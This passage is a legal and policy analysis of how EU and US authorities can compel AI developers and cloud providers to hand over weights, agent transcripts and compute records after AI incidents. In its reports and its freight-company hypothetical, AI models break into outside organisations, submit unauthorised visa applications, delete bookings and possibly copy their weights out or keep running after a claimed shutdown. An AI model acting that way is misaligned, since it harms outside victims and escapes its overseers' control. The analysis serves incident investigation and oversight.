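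The weights are also useless without software that specifies how to combine them. Volunteers and companies have written standard programs that do this for openly released models, but a developer's private model may have an unusual design and depend on code written for particular chips. Google, for instance, runs Gemini on chips it designs itself, and the code for those won't run unchanged on an Nvidia server. Running an agent also requires its standing instructions, the tools it used, the program that passed results between them, and an imitation of the systems it attacked. Setting all this up might take days if the company's engineers help. It could take weeks if they hand over only what the decision lists, and a missing component might then make the model behave differently without anyone noticing.

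Evaluators can avoid most of this work by using the company's own servers, where the hardware and software are already in place. They would still need accounts, security keys and permission to reach systems that most employees can't open. The Commission can demand this access in its decision, but the evaluators would also need an engineer to help them understand the file structure.

So an investigator with a day or two shouldn't ask for a copy of the weights first. The sealed hash already identifies the weights the company had on Friday night, and the Commission can request a copy later if the early tests justify it.

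### Finding the evaluators

The AI Office's own staff can carry out an evaluation, but the unit responsible had only 36 people in July. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the office. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, described the addition as an enforcement team of 38. The Commission would probably also want outside experts for a difficult case, and the regulation provides several ways to appoint them.

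The Commission ordinarily chooses experts through an open call, in which they apply and it selects among them. This would take weeks at least, which is far too long after an incident. The Commission may use such a call to build a standing list in advance, then choose people from it without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, so a member with the right skills and no conflict of interest could start on the day the Commission called. EU procurement rules offer another option, but probably not a faster one.

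Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Commission has to consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any provider, or has had a contract with the provider under evaluation or any other in at least the previous 12 months. The people who know most about testing frontier models often learned it by working for the companies that make them. Irregular, for example, ran the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into three organisations. It would know what to examine, but could hardly judge those tests independently.

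A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, because the regulation only requires the Commission to take it into account. Experts must also declare their interests, keep what they see confidential and follow security protocols, which the Commission has to assess before it appoints them. The Commission can complete these steps in advance for a standing list of experts, which would save days when it needs access urgently.

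The company can object to an expert it considers biased or unqualified, but the regulation doesn't halt the evaluation while the Commission considers the objection. The Commission may end the expert's appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

### Urgent interim measures

Article 5(3) of the regulation appears to give the Commission an emergency power. Before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. One example in the text is keeping a model off the market. The trade publication PPC Land described the same provision in the draft, so it remained after the consultation.

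The word "including" before that example suggests that other orders are possible. The Commission might try to order a developer to suspend a model, to stop deleting logs, or to open its systems that evening. But it first needs a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, which requires evidence that would establish a breach if nobody rebutted it. In the freight case, the Commission would be asking for the logs because it didn't yet have that evidence. The power is more useful for stopping a model whose developer has already admitted the problem than for getting logs.

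It is also doubtful whether the AI Act supports the implementing regulation's power to order interim measures. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of its parent law but can't add new powers to it. The European Commission based this one on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures. The Digital Services Act expressly grants a power to order them, which suggests that legislators would have done the same in the AI Act if they had wanted to. The AI Act's list of conduct that the Commission can fine also doesn't mention disobeying an interim measure.

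The Commission can reply that Article 93 of the Act already lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so an urgent order to do the same may only affect when it uses a power it already has. It can also cite *Camera Care* (1980), a competition case in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures although the regulation then in force didn't mention them, because otherwise its final decisions might come too late to matter. A court might be less willing to accept the power here, because the Commission has written it into its own rules, whereas the power in *Camera Care* was implied by the main legislation.

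The reply based on Article 93 works reasonably well for an order to take a model off the market, but badly for an order to hand over evidence, because Article 93 isn't about evidence. An investigator who wants access would be safer using Article 92.

### Access so far

The EU sought access to Anthropic's frontier model Mythos for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to Stan. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered the access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission's power to compel access was not yet in force, so Anthropic was free to refuse, and the length of the negotiation doesn't indicate how long an access decision would take.

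The Commission has not announced an access decision against any company since gaining the power in August. After the summer break-ins, it continued to ask for documents. 黃 reports that spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed at a briefing on 25 November that OpenAI and Anthropic had each received two information requests and answered both, with the second replies arriving the day before. That was 126 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. In early December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies, according to Stanciuc.

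If the Commission judges those replies insufficient, it can evaluate the models to check compliance. It can also evaluate them on the ground of systemic risk, whether or not the replies are sufficient.

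## Compelling evidence from developers in the United States

The European Commission can order a developer to open its systems to evaluators. California and New York haven't given any agency that power in their AI laws, so an American investigator has to use general powers over businesses. A search warrant can produce records within hours, but only if a judge finds probable cause of a crime. The other powers usually take weeks to produce records.

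### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an agency inspect weights or logs. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lets New York's attorney general sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own frontier AI framework (the published plan for managing catastrophic risk). The section gives the attorney general no power to find out whether any of this happened. It also preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. In the freight case, the developer would blame the contractor, and the state couldn't check that claim without the transcripts.

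New York may be able to fill part of the gap by regulation. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* authorises DIGIT, the office that will receive incident reports, to adopt rules to implement the law. DIGIT may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for "post-critical safety incident information". It could, for example, require a developer to send a list of the relevant transcripts and checkpoints within one day of reporting an incident, with a hash and a scheduled deletion date for each.

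A rule could go further and require the transcripts themselves. That still looks like reporting, though a company would probably argue that information about an incident means only a description of it. A rule that let officials run the model or search the company's servers would be much harder to defend, because the section covers reporting and publication but doesn't mention inspection.

New York agencies must normally allow 60 days for public comment, so an ordinary rule proposed on 1 January, when the act takes effect, couldn't be final before March. DIGIT could immediately adopt an emergency rule lasting up to 90 days if public safety required it. Once a rule existed, developers would have to provide the information after every incident without a separate demand. The attorney general could probably seek penalties from a large developer that ignored the rule, because section 1427 covers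 documents required under the law.

The White House has tried to create a federal reporting duty by announcing one. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that on 8 October Anthropic told the State Department about 20 visa applications that one of its models had submitted during testing, 19 in August and one in May. The department hadn't processed any of them. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, declared that notifying the government of incidents and correcting them was "not optional" for AI companies. Its statement mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers but no statute, and it doesn't explain what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident. Andrew Ferguson, who co-chairs the task force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has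 legal power to compel evidence.

### The general powers compared

The table lists the powers roughly from slowest to fastest. Statutes mostly let whoever issues the demand set the deadline, so the times shown are typical, and companies often negotiate extensions.

| Power | Who can use it | Grounds needed | What it reaches | Usual time to produce | Self-executing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC 6(b) order | FTC | A business practice the FTC wants to study | Written reports and answers | About 45 days | Barely: small daily penalties, after a notice and a 30-day wait |
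| FTC civil investigative demand | FTC | A possible unfair or deceptive practice | Documents, data, objects, answers and testimony | About 30 days | No |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | The president, and agencies acting for the president | A need connected with the act | Information, records, premises, property and testimony | No settled practice for incidents | Partly: wilful refusal is a crime |
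| State attorney general's subpoena | Attorney general | A possible breach of state law | Documents, objects and testimony | Two to four weeks | Usually not |
| Congressional subpoena | A House or Senate committee | A subject on which Congress could legislate | Documents and testimony | One to two weeks | On paper: refusal is a crime, but prosecution needs a vote |
| Search warrant | Police and prosecutors, with a judge's approval | Probable cause of a crime | Whatever the warrant describes | Hours, once a judge has signed it | Yes |

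### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and section 20 lets the FTC send a civil investigative demand to anyone who may have evidence of one, including outside testers and customers who are not suspects themselves. The act's definition of documentary material includes logs, electronic files and data stored in any medium, which plainly covers agent transcripts and almost certainly covers weights. A demand only requires the company to hand over material, and doesn't let FTC staff log in to the research cluster and search it themselves.

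An FTC commissioner must sign each demand, under a resolution that the whole commission has approved. In November 2023 the FTC adopted a ten-year resolution for investigations of AI products and services, so its staff can get a demand signed without waiting for another vote. The law requires a "reasonable" period for the reply but sets no minimum. The FTC usually allows about 30 days, but a three-day deadline for forty named transcripts might well be reasonable in an emergency.

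The investigation has to concern a possible unfair or deceptive practice, and the freight case doesn't clearly fit. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers, so six weeks of lost bookings might count. Deception would be easier to investigate if the developer had promised publicly that its test models couldn't reach the internet, because the transcripts would be evidence of whether the promise was true.

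The FTC can also order companies under section 6(b) of the act to file written reports or answer questions. It doesn't need to suspect anyone of breaking the law, because the purpose is to study an industry. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. The companies had 45 days to respond, and the agency published its staff report about a year later. In September 2025 it asked seven companies about the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers, as Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) reported. These studies can take years, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025).

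A 6(b) order is therefore nearly useless during an incident but could be quite useful before one. The FTC could ask every large developer how long it keeps agent transcripts, which teams hold them and how quickly it could export them. An investigator who already had those answers could write a much shorter demand when an incident occurred.

### The 2026 inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now using its civil investigative demands on OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies behind the summer's break-ins. An FTC spokesperson confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating both of them and other AI companies over safety risks (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). Walker reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, while CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety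 incidents* says only that it began "this summer".

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Summer, before 21 July | The FTC begins its investigation | – |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face intrusion | 0 |
| 30 September | The FTC confirms the investigation | 71 |
| 14 October | It sends demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic | 85 |
| 26 October | It sends demands for testimony to Anthropic executives | 97 |

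Each of the FTC's demands for documents was more than 50 pages long. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that the FTC wanted material on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The last two help a consumer protection agency compare what a company promised with what it did, but they wouldn't show whether an AI agent was still running.

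*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC". In late October the FTC widened the inquiry to individuals. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify. The agency wouldn't name those companies, and it planned to send demands to more organisations. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

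Neither the FTC nor the companies have announced when the documents were due. If the agency allowed its usual 30 days, the deadline was 13 November, 115 days after OpenAI's disclosure. At least 12 weeks passed between the start of the investigation and the first demands, though no law required the FTC to wait that long. It had the AI resolution and could have sent a two-page demand for the Hugging Face transcripts in July. But a broad inquiry into an industry's safety practices takes time to plan, and the break-in was already over. The 85 days between OpenAI's disclosure and the demands therefore reflect the pace of a policy investigation, and the FTC might move much faster if a model were still loose.

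### State attorneys general

California's attorney general can investigate before suing anyone. Sections 11180 and 11181 of the state's Government Code let the head of a department inspect and copy records, send written questions, and issue subpoenas for documents, objects and testimony. The inquiry must concern a matter within the department's jurisdiction, and the attorney general is responsible for enforcing SB 53. The attorney general could therefore demand agent transcripts to check whether a large developer had followed its framework, for example a promise to monitor its agents. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so a California court would clearly have authority over them and could enforce the subpoena.

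The OES might try to use the same sections, since incident reports are now part of its business. But it belongs to the governor's office, and a company could argue that it isn't a "department". Even if the OES won that argument, it would need a court to enforce a subpoena against a company that refused.

In New York, section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general issue subpoenas while investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. A single course of conduct counts as repeated if it affects more than one person. Until a court orders the company to comply, the penalty for ignoring such a subpoena is at most $50 plus any damages.

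A subpoena under the Martin Act, New York's securities fraud law, is stronger. Disobeying one without reasonable cause is a misdemeanour, so the power is self-executing. The Act covers statements to investors, and Curi reported that Anthropic was pitching one of the largest share offerings in history on the day the FTC demanded its executives' testimony. If a company told investors that it had disclosed all its serious incidents, the attorney general could demand the logs to check. The Act wouldn't help with an incident unrelated to selling securities.

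New York is also hiring people to do this work. On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and help investigators elsewhere in the office. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. The unit adds no new legal power, but lawyers who already know what a checkpoint is can write a usable subpoena in an hour and are less likely to lose three weeks by asking for the wrong thing.

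In April 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier subpoenaed OpenAI for information about how it handles users' threats to harm themselves or others. According to GigaLaw's *Florida Attorney General Issues Subpoenas to OpenAI Over Threats*, he announced a criminal investigation at the same time and continued an existing civil one. Running both gives a state more options, because a civil investigation can proceed on suspicion alone and a criminal one can lead to a warrant.

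### Congress

A congressional committee can subpoena almost anyone about any subject on which Congress could pass a law, which clearly includes AI incidents. It doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing. The Constitution doesn't mention this power, but the Supreme Court recognised it in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) as a necessary part of legislating. Many House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone, so one could go out the same day. Committees usually start with a letter asking for voluntary cooperation. If they then issue a subpoena, they typically allow a week or two to comply.

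Wilful refusal is a federal misdemeanour punishable by one to 12 months in prison. But the House or Senate must first vote to refer the case to prosecutors, who may decline to prosecute. A conviction would also punish the witness without producing the logs.

Developers would have a practical reason to resist giving technical evidence to a congressional committee, because Congress can publish what it receives, even if the company calls it a trade secret, and few committees can securely store a model's weights. Committees are much better at getting executives to explain under oath when they learned of an incident and whom they told. In the Hugging Face case, sworn testimony could have answered some questions that OpenAI's first statement left open, but it couldn't have replaced the transcripts.

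### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct industry for national defence. Its section 705 grants the broadest power in the table apart from the warrant. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president may obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", take sworn testimony, require companies to keep records, and inspect their records, premises or property. Servers and weights are property, so section 705 is the closest equivalent in American law to a European access decision.

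According to notes in the U.S. Code, an executive order gives federal agencies the subpoena power for work the president has delegated to them. Before section 705 is used, a competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must establish that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. Both steps can be quick when the developer holds the only copy of the logs. The company may supply a certified copy of its records instead of bringing the originals to a place the official chooses. A certified copy would suit an investigator who already had the hashes.

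Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is negligible for a large developer, but an executive would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a federal court to order compliance with a subpoena.

The difficult condition is that the information must be necessary or appropriate for carrying out the act. Carrying out the act includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. An inquiry into whether a military supplier can control its models would therefore probably qualify, but one into who deleted a freight company's bookings probably wouldn't.

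In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to impose reporting requirements on AI companies. Executive Order 14110 required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report on the training, who owned and possessed the weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports. Companies would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions and seven days, the shortest deadline in the proposal, to answer any follow-up. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

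Trump has since described the act as one of the laws that already let the government rein in AI threats. Experts cited by Phillips (2026) in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* warn that nobody has tested such tools against frontier models.

Section 705 is in force in early December 2026, but probably only until 11 December unless Congress extends the act again. The act was due to expire on 30 September, and section 705 isn't among the few provisions exempt from that date, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In August the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted another extension, in a bill whose neighbouring sections run to 11 December. The president signed the final version on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Roll Call's *Defense Production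 Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the government was still spending money under the act in October. A House committee has approved a longer renewal by 41 votes to none, according to Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

If Congress misses the date, the president might still be able to use section 705, which grants these powers while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". A company would argue that the act's termination clause ends section 705 along with nearly everything else. The government seems to have the better argument, because the two-year period would have no effect if the section expired with the act. But the president could still use the power only to enforce or administer the act, and little of the act would remain in force.

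### Search warrants

A federal judge can approve a warrant by telephone or email under Rule 4.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Most states allow something similar. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a Supreme Court case about blood tests for drunk drivers, Chief Justice John Roberts noted that judges in one Kansas county had returned signed warrants by email in less than 15 minutes.

A warrant application for an AI developer's records would take longer to write than a drunk-driving application, which is largely a form. It would have to explain what an agent transcript is, why it is evidence, and which of the company's millions of files the officers want. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe the things that officers may seize, so "all model weights" would invite a challenge. "Every checkpoint running on the research cluster between 6 p.m. on Tuesday and 6 a.m. on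 Wednesday" is much safer. A prosecutor with technical help could perhaps write the application in an afternoon, and officers could arrive that evening.

Federal officers must carry out a warrant between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. unless the judge finds good cause for another time. They can copy data on the spot and search it later. A warrant can cover weights as well as logs, because Rule 41 covers property used to commit a crime, which arguably includes a model that broke into a company's booking system. A warrant can't compel the model's engineers to help, though, and without the encryption keys officers may be unable to read what they seize.

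Officers can search without a warrant in urgent circumstances, for instance to save a life or to stop someone from destroying evidence. This exception is harder to justify when officers can reach a judge by phone in 15 minutes. They can also secure a place while they wait for a warrant. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that police acted lawfully when they kept a man out of his home for about two hours while they got a warrant to look for drugs. The equivalent at a developer would be to keep engineers away from the research cluster. Officers would also need to cut off remote access, since an engineer could delete the transcripts just as easily from home.

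### Why probable cause is the obstacle

Probable cause requires much less than proof, and officers can search a place even if its owner is not a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper for photographs of people who had attacked officers, although nobody suspected the newspaper of taking part. A judge could likewise approve a search of a developer's servers for evidence against an outsider who had misused its model.

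An anonymous claim can also help support a warrant. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police received an unsigned letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs, confirmed several of its predictions about the couple's travel, and got a warrant. In the freight case, the company's access log would corroborate part of the anonymous post.

The harder requirement for a warrant is identifying a crime. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access computers without authorisation, and a model isn't a person. The White House task force called Anthropic's visa applications "fraudulent", but visa fraud requires someone who knowingly makes a false statement. If no employee knew what the model was submitting, a prosecutor who wanted the logs would struggle to name the offence. Failing to report an incident under SB 53 or the RAISE Act isn't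 a crime either, because both laws provide only civil penalties. A fatal accident might support a warrant, since states punish some deaths caused by criminal negligence, but officers would need evidence of the negligence before seeing the records.

The developer's Friday statement would make a warrant easier to get, because a contractor who used a stolen password to delete bookings has probably committed a crime. If investigators believed the anonymous post instead, their grounds for a warrant would be weakest, even though the public-safety reason to read the transcripts would be strongest. They would then probably have to rely on a subpoena and wait.

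## Obtaining compute records from cloud providers, at home and abroad

A developer that receives a subpoena searches for and exports the records itself. But many developers rent their chips, and the company that owns the chips keeps its own records, mainly for billing. The owner usually has less reason than the developer to distort them, although Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in AI developers that rent from them. In the freight case, investigators could check the developer's claim on Friday that the activity had stopped against these records.

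### What the provider can see

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six cloud companies and read the privacy policies of several more to find out what data the companies collect. The table applies their findings to the freight case.

| Record | Does the provider usually have it? | Can the customer disguise it? | Use in the freight case |
|---|---|---|---|
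| Name, payment details, login addresses | Yes | Fairly easily | Which company rented the server |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all | Whether the machines were still reserved on Saturday |
| Power draw and network traffic | Yes, for maintenance and sometimes billing | Partly, usually by running more slowly | Whether the machines were busy, and whom they contacted |
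| How hard each chip and its memory worked | Some providers do | As above | Whether the chips were probably running an AI model |
| Code, prompts, outputs and weights | No | Not applicable | What the model was told to do |

A traffic record typically contains addresses, times and volumes, but not the messages themselves. Comparing the record with the login time in the freight company's log could identify the machine that made the connection. A transfer of two terabytes to an unfamiliar address that night would suggest that somebody, or the model, had copied the weights out.

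A cloud provider knows least about a developer's jobs when the developer rents a whole cluster for months. The provider's records might show that the developer had 10,000 chips all week, but not which job ran on which chip, because the developer's own software scheduled the jobs. An investigator would need that software's logs to connect a machine with a model.

Cloud providers promise not to look at customers' code and data except when necessary to keep the service running or when the law compels them. Some now sell hardware that prevents them from looking. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, protected areas inside a processor that isolate a running program from the cloud provider's management software. If a court ordered the provider to hand over the prompts inside one, the provider would have nothing readable to give.

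A chip's power draw can reveal what kind of program it is running without anyone inspecting the program. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe to measure the electric current supplied to a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a trained model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen. A customer can fake the chip's own usage readings more easily than the current in its supply cable.

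Even so, an investigator would learn from the method only that a chip was running some language model. The method also needs a probe in the right rack, and it was tested on one chip, while a large model runs on many. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise AI work as something else.

### From chip-hours to operations

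Billing records also allow a rough estimate of how much computing a customer did. The formula is:

operations = chips × time in seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer used. Suppose a developer says it trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, well under the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. The cloud provider's invoices show that the developer rented 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days.

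1. 20,000 chips for 60 days is 28.8 million chip-hours, or about 1.04 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
2. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the chips could have done at most 1.03 × 10^26 operations.
3. At 40% utilisation, a realistic figure for a large training run, they did about 4.1 × 10^25.

The claim is consistent with the invoices, because the chips would have had to run at more than 97% of their peak speed to cross the threshold, which large training runs don't achieve.

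But the invoice doesn't show what numerical precision the developer used. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and SB 53 counts operations regardless of precision. With 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips would cross the threshold at 49% utilisation, which is possible. To settle the question, an investigator would need the training records, or at least the provider's measurements of chip utilisation.

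Small differences in the assumptions can change the answer a lot. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the 16-bit speed above, that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, and roughly 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26.

The same formula can estimate how much text a model could have processed after its developer claimed to have shut it down. A model with a trillion weights fits on two servers with a total of 16 H200 chips. Suppose the developer says at 6 p.m. on Friday that it has shut the model down, but the provider's records show both servers busy until 6 p.m. on Sunday. Those 48 hours amount to 768 chip-hours. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so at 10% utilisation, which is plausible for a model generating text, the servers performed about 2.7 × 10^20 operations.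 A model that uses all its weights needs about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so the servers could have processed about 137 million tokens, or roughly 100 million English words.

This would be a good reason to doubt the Friday statement, though it wouldn't disprove it. The servers might have been running a different model, or an engineer might have been replaying Tuesday's events to find out what went wrong. The estimate also wouldn't show whether the chips ran one job or 50, or whether the customer was also using another provider's chips.

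The weekend's work is also about 370,000 times smaller than the 10^26 threshold, so a monitoring system designed to find large training runs would not detect it. An investigator has to ask about particular machines and hours.

### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

Cloud companies keep invoices for years for tax and accounting, but they can delete minute-by-minute power and traffic data much sooner. The United States has twice started to require more record-keeping.

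President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the threshold for its reports on computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. It also told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models. In January 2024 the department proposed detailed rules that would have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, keep the information for two years after the account closed, and report a large foreign training run within 15 days.

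Heim and colleagues note that critics said the identity checks would do little against hackers, intrude on privacy and drive foreign customers to other countries' clouds. Heim and colleagues wanted narrower checks that applied only to customers with enough chips to train a frontier model, including American customers.

The department hadn't finished the rules when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and it doesn't appear to have issued a final version since. It could have continued with the identity checks, because they also rested on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021. Without final rules, cloud companies in the United States have no general duty to identify their customers, whereas banks do. Even if the proposal had become law, it wouldn't have helped in the freight case, because the customer there could be a company based in San Francisco.

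### Export controls and the rule of November 2026

The Export Administration Regulations, which govern sales of advanced American chips abroad, require the parties to a covered transaction to keep contracts, invoices and correspondence for five years. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask to inspect and copy these records without a judge's prior approval. The records can show who received a batch of chips, but seldom what the buyer ran on them.

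For a long time, renting out a chip didn't count as exporting it, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could rent them in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) traces BIS's position on renting to an opinion the bureau issued in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014.

A January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register now requires certain applicants for chip-export licences to list remote users who are in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The company receiving the chips must also check its customers' identities to keep out unauthorised users.

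A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. If a data centre takes on such a customer later, whoever provides access to the computing power needs a licence then. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027.

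"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count together, so a customer can't avoid the rule by spreading its work across a connected network.

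The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect owners. This is probably the rule's most useful feature for an investigator. If someone used a shell company to launch an attack from a Singapore data centre, the operator should already have asked who owned the company.

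The rule also requires exporters to get licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

None of this is a log of what ran on the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the purpose is to stop companies from getting around chip export limits by renting. A rogue model running on 16 H200s would use about 2% of the threshold. The main licence requirement also depends on where the customer is headquartered, so a dangerous test by an American developer in the United States wouldn't trigger it.

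### The EU AI Act stops at the developer

Like Article 91, Article 92 doesn't reach a cloud company that only hosts someone else's model, because the duty to give access and the fine for refusing both fall on the model's provider. An access decision can cover the servers that host the model, but a developer can give officials access only to what it controls. That includes its own rented account, but not the cloud company's billing system or readings that only the cloud company has.

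Google, Microsoft and Amazon complicate this because they develop models as well as rent out chips. The AI Office can send them requests about their own models. If it asked Google about chips that Anthropic had rented, Google could reply that the request did not concern a Google model.

If the developer cooperates, the AI Office can get around the gap fairly easily. Customers can normally download usage reports from their cloud accounts, so the office could request those from the developer under Article 91. It could also ask the developer to authorise the cloud company to send the same figures directly to the office, so that the developer couldn't edit them. The Act doesn't clearly let the office require that authorisation.

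Under the EU's NIS2 Directive, national cybersecurity authorities can inspect important cloud and data-centre companies and demand data from them, but only to check how well they manage their own security. This power might cover a case where a model had escaped through a flaw in the cloud company's systems. Investigators need a criminal case to get most other compute records in Europe.

### The Stored Communications Act

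In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what a cloud company may tell the government about its customers. It applies to companies that offer storage or "processing services" to the public over a network, and renting out chips fits that description well. The Act doesn't cover a data centre that serves only its owner, and arguably doesn't cover a cluster built for a single customer. Where the Act doesn't apply, an ordinary subpoena or warrant would.

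Investigators need stronger legal process for more revealing data:

- A subpoena is enough for the customer's name, address, payment details, length and type of service, and session times. It can be an agency's administrative subpoena.
- Other records about the customer need a court order. The government must give specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. This is easier to satisfy than probable cause.
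- The contents of the customer's files need a search warrant in practice.

A subpoena could therefore confirm who rented the servers in the freight case and perhaps when they were in use. Obtaining power readings and traffic records would probably require the court order. The Federal Trade Commission couldn't get such an order for its safety inquiry, because that isn't a criminal investigation.

But the act also lets a provider disclose records with the customer's consent, and a developer with nothing to hide could sign a consent form within minutes. Investigators should ask for consent in the first call. A refusal wouldn't prove wrongdoing, but it would help them decide where to direct their effort.

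The act has an unusual gap that might help the victim: it restricts what providers may tell the government but lets them give private parties records other than contents. The act would therefore let the cloud provider tell the freight company which customer had used the server, although the provider's contract with the developer or a privacy law might still forbid it.

A provider may give the government both records and contents without a subpoena, order or warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to someone requires disclosure without delay. This would cover a model that could switch off hospital ventilators, but not lost freight bookings. The largest cloud companies have staff on call for such requests, so disclosure could take less than an hour.

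The provider can also refuse, because the emergency rule permits disclosure but does not require it. A cautious lawyer might well hesitate if the request concerned the company's biggest customer and a new kind of emergency. While the investigator waits for a court order, a section 2703(f) letter can at least stop the provider from deleting the records it has.

### Records held abroad

Where an American cloud company keeps its chips matters less than it used to. Under the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The act ended a dispute, by then before the Supreme Court, over a warrant that a US court had issued in December 2013 for emails Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft had argued that the warrant had no force there.

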